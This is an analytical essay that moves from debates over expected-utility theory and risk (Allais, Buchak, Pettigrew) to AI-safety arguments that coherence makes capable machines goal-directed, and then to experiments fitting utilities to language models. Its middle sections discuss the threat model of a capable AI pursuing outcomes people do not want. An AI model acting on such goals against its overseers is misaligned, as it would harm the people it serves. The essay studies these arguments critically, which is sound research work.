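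The second half of the dilemma depends on instrumental reason being permissive about risk. Thoma defends this with the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes each one equally. Whether he keeps 40 cookies or gives them up for an even chance of 100, he seems to be pursuing cookies reasonably. The example is persuasive, so Hammond's side needs some other reason why Frieda must follow her later preferences.

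In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak responds similarly to a related argument by Rachael Briggs. If Frieda treats her future choices as fixed, as though somebody else were going to make them, she can't also regard the free route to the gamble as available, because it depends on a later choice that she has ruled out. If she can commit to a whole plan, she can choose resolutely and avoid the loss.

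### Weighing risk differently

In her own theory, Buchak tries to say how far such permissiveness extends. The Stanford entry on rivals to EU theory explains the motivation with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but is unwilling to risk ending up with none. EU theory has to treat them alike, by assigning the second cup less utility than the first. Buchak instead gives the second drinker a separate risk function, *r*, which measures how much weight he puts on good results he might not get.

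The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements are weighted by less than their probability, and unlikely ones by much less.

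This accounts for Allais's case without appealing to regret. Let the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million be 0, 1 and 2. The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.20 = 1.09, so EU theory recommends it over the certain 100 million, which has a utility of 1. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble's value is only 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.990, so the agent takes the certain 100 million. In the second question, the chance of 500 million has a value of 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and the chance of 100 million has a value of 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so she chooses the chance of 500 million.

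Richard Pettigrew objects that such an agent does maximise expected utility if we describe each outcome together with the gamble it belongs to. He calculates each outcome's new utility by dividing its contribution to the gamble's risk-weighted value by its probability. Buchak replies that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognisable in the agent's preferences. In one gamble, the original utilities are 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the new ones are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the worst outcome ranks above the best. Subtracting 3 from each original utility doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the new utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the best outcome ranks above the worst.

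Pettigrew also argues that agents like Buchak's estimate the value of their options badly. Take a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each worth 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. An expected-utility maximiser values each bet at 50, and an agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 for the first agent and 5,625 + 625 = 6,250 for the second, so the second agent's estimates are further from the true values.

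Buchak answers that the value of an option measures how well it serves the agent's aims compared with the alternatives, rather than estimating what it will yield. Someone who cares more about the worse cases will not treat all errors alike. She concedes that her agents can't see themselves as aiming at accuracy in Pettigrew's sense. That seems acceptable, since the squared-error measure already assumes that good and bad cases should be treated alike, which she disputes.

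Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, suggests that Hampton can be read as also objecting to how EU theory treats risk. On this reading, the theory handles instrumental reasoning clumsily in exceptional conditions, such as when probabilities are very small. Thalos's own objection is a variation on this one, and she also directs it at theories like Buchak's. She argues that these theories evaluate each decision separately, although people have to live with the combined results of many decisions. A colleague of Paul Samuelson, for example, refused a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100 but was willing to accept a hundred such tosses together. Samuelson thought this was inconsistent, but Thalos defends the colleague's choices.

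Her reading suits Allais's case better than Diamond's. Weighing risk differently doesn't justify the doctor's preference for the toss, because there is no better outcome for *r* to apply to. The outcome has utility *k* whether Ann or Ben gets the kidney, so the toss is worth *k* whatever the doctor's risk function is. Her preference also violates state-wise dominance, which Buchak accepts and which is much weaker than independence. Under this requirement, an agent must like one option at least as much as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. The doctor ranks Ben's getting the kidney equal to what the toss produces on heads or on tails, yet she likes giving it straight to him less than tossing the coin. Unless we write fairness into the outcomes, Buchak's theory, like expected-utility theory, is too consequentialist to allow her preference.

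## Does coherent choice make an agent goal-directed?

Hampton wrote about how people reason, but some researchers who worry about advanced AI have used expected-utility theory to predict how very capable machines will behave. They argue that a machine will waste things it values unless it chooses as an expected-utility maximiser does, and that a capable machine will not be so wasteful. Many readers conclude from this that such a machine will be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains the term as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A very capable machine that favoured outcomes people did not want could be dangerous.

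### From money pumps to goals

The argument relies on money pumps, series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that together leave it worse off. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a cent to have pineapple instead. He then accepts two free swaps, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, which leave him with mushroom again and a cent poorer. If he will pay a cent for every swap, he loses three cents a round, or $3 over a hundred rounds.

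Yudkowsky describes a trap much like Frieda's for people with Allais's preferences. Before a coin toss that decides whether they get anything, they pay a cent to swap the safe prize for the gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another cent to swap back.

Another of his examples shows what kind of utility such arguments establish. Robert runs a hospital on a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his choices will be consistent with some maximum price per life, leaving aside options too large for his budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between. A maximum of $510,000 describes his choices as well as one of $590,000. Yudkowsky stresses that Robert may never think of a price. This is utility on the constructive reading, since the price describes Robert's choices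 but he makes them because he wants to save lives.

We can set out the whole argument in four steps.

1. A sufficiently capable machine avoids sure losses.
2. An agent that avoids sure losses has preferences that obey the axioms.
3. We can represent any agent whose preferences obey the axioms as maximising expected utility.
4. Any agent we can represent in this way is goal-directed.

Only the third step is a theorem. In this essay, Yudkowsky concludes that utilities and probabilities are the obvious default for describing how an advanced machine would look to us, but he does not assert the fourth step.

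### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah argued that an agent doesn't necessarily have goals just because a utility function fits its behaviour, and Grace sets out his argument before replying to it. In his example, a robot does nothing but twitch on the floor. We can assign utility 1 to every history of the world in which the robot follows its actual policy at every moment, and 0 to all other histories. The robot then gets an expected utility of 1 by twitching exactly as it does, which is the maximum possible. The same construction works for any behaviour, so we can't predict anything about what a machine will do from knowing only that some utility function fits it.

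Hampton's question about what utilities represent applies here. We derived the utilities from the robot's policy, so they cannot explain why it twitches.

The construction also depends on a broad definition of an outcome, which counts the twitches as part of the history. We could instead let utility depend only on the state of the world at the end. The axioms would then exclude a great deal, but an agent could break them without losing anything by its own standards. The doctor in Diamond's case might pay a cent for a fair toss. If we count only kidneys and money, she has wasted the cent, but she bought something she cared about. The coherence argument therefore has a problem under either definition. Maximising utility does not make an agent goal-directed if outcomes include everything it might care about, and an agent can avoid waste without obeying the axioms if outcomes include less.

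Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. He suggests that if an expected-utility model of a system is a good one, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed. This is attractive because a utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch and cannot predict the next one, whereas "it is trying to win at chess" is a short description that predicts moves in positions nobody has seen. But whether a good model of this kind exists for a given machine is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the axioms.

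### Pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but thinks it can make some behaviour more likely. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function fits this sequence of purchases. But if the program really has preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the program and its makers then have a reason to correct it, and more coherent programs may outcompete it.

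She expects such corrections to make a machine less conflicted but otherwise leave it much as it was. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. It will also stop undoing its own work, and so pursue what it wants more effectively.

This is a good answer to anyone reassured by the twitching robot, but it depends on a realist reading, on which something inside the machine counts as a preference and can conflict with its other preferences. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing about where to go, and we expect the second car to drive off eventually. She admits that it is less obvious what preferences inside a single creature would be, and that coherence arguments may not apply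 to a creature that only has tendencies to behave in certain ways. She also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and humans still choose inconsistently in Allais's case after hundreds of thousands of years.

Her assistant also wants memberships and money before any pressure acts on it. Becoming coherent only makes it better at getting them. An argument that advanced machines will have goals at all has to rest on something other than coherence, such as what people build them to do.

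### Do agents that avoid losses obey the axioms?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that the coherence argument fails earlier, at the step from avoiding losses to obeying the axioms. He examines the theorems people often cite for this step. Losses do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. They do appear in Dutch book arguments, but those concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but that theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky describes his own examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

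Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if it gains a dollar. But suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well not make her prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, and no utility function represents her preferences, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, she would prefer the egg with the extra dollar.

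There is a money pump for her too. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar, although neither swap went against her preferences. But her preferences didn't require her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she keeps the album once she has given up the egg and the dollar. He shows that the policy protects her against every money pump for completeness and never requires her to act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own later choices.

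The policy makes her choice depend on what she turned down earlier, which Hammond's consistency premise rules out. Someone who thinks the doctor is right to stop after one fair toss has already rejected that premise. Shah's construction does not save the argument either, because a utility function over whole histories would fit this woman's behaviour without representing her attitude to the egg and the album.

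Thornley's argument also affects the other axioms. Johan Gustafsson defended the axioms with money pumps in a 2022 book, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness. Even if completeness is assumed, continuity is hard to support with a money pump. The woman who puts seeing her sister before any amount of money will pay a cent for the tiniest improvement in her chances of seeing her. That may be extravagant, but she gets something she wants, so she has not suffered a sure loss.

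We can also doubt that capable machines will avoid every money pump. To exploit a machine, somebody has to know its preferences, have the right goods to trade, and want to exploit it. Its makers might do better to work on other improvements. Companies whose boards decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even when each board member's preferences are consistent, and many of these companies prosper. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but replies that a machine will still look coherent to us if its mistakes are too subtle for us to notice. He may be right, but we can't tell what produces a machine's behaviour from the fact that it looks coherent to us.

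### What reason requires and what engineers can build

Thornley points out that philosophers usually offer money pumps as evidence that rationality requires the axioms, while writers on AI safety use them to predict that advanced machines will obey the axioms. If Hampton was right that rationality does not require the axioms, better reasoners need not converge on expected-utility theory. A machine that refuses to break a promise for a better result, or that insists on a fair toss, is not necessarily reasoning badly, so we cannot assume that it would drop these habits if it became more intelligent.

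Hampton's conclusion does not prevent engineers from writing a program that calculates the expected utility of each option and chooses the highest. The utilities help to produce every choice the program makes, so the realist reading is true of it by design, whether or not reason requires anyone to choose this way. Training that rewards a machine for bringing about a certain result might produce something similar without anyone writing the utilities down. Experiments would have to establish whether it has done so in a particular machine.

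### Utilities fitted to language models

Most such experiments so far concern language models. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed these in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models do not always give the same answer.

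To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. On this model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 2 and 1 and variances of ½ each, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

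The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The value that larger models placed on lotteries was also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

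These utilities are much more informative than the twitching robot's, because they predict choices that the researchers did not use to fit them. But a good fit to one set of questions may not extend to others. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the inconsistencies in the models' answers. If the noise is the same for every item, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition significantly in nearly all cases, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

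One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between outcomes, so their formula allows some violations of the condition, but not a cycle like this one.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may combine several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A, and a third from C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Such a mixture often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. If something similar happens inside the models, a system could pursue goals without having one coherent set of them. But the researchers claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.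 For one model, the best fit needed nearly five rankings of cities by population. That question has a right answer, so several rankings do not always mean several sets of values.

The models in this study were fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Consistency also seems to depend on what the questions are about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving lives and about public policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and 93.6% even for a model with 9 billion parameters. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. Their result concerns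 how well models judge other people's preferences, so it is weaker evidence about any preferences the models themselves have.

### Do the fitted utilities drive behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So these networks contain information about how they rank outcomes, which we would not expect on a purely constructive reading. But a probe can pick up information that a network does not use when it chooses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices change.

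Zhou and Ackerman instead tested whether the fitted utilities matter outside the questions used to measure them. They gave the models writing tasks, including essays, grant abstracts and translations, and presented each as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in one version of the task and low in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

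If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better for outcomes they ranked high. Those entries won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models were able to write better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor, so they did not ignore what was at stake.

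The experiment tests only one way preferences might matter. Earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman mention, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A person who ranks two charities far apart might also write equally good essays for both, out of habit or professional pride. But knowing an outcome's fitted utility does not seem to help predict how hard these models will work for it.
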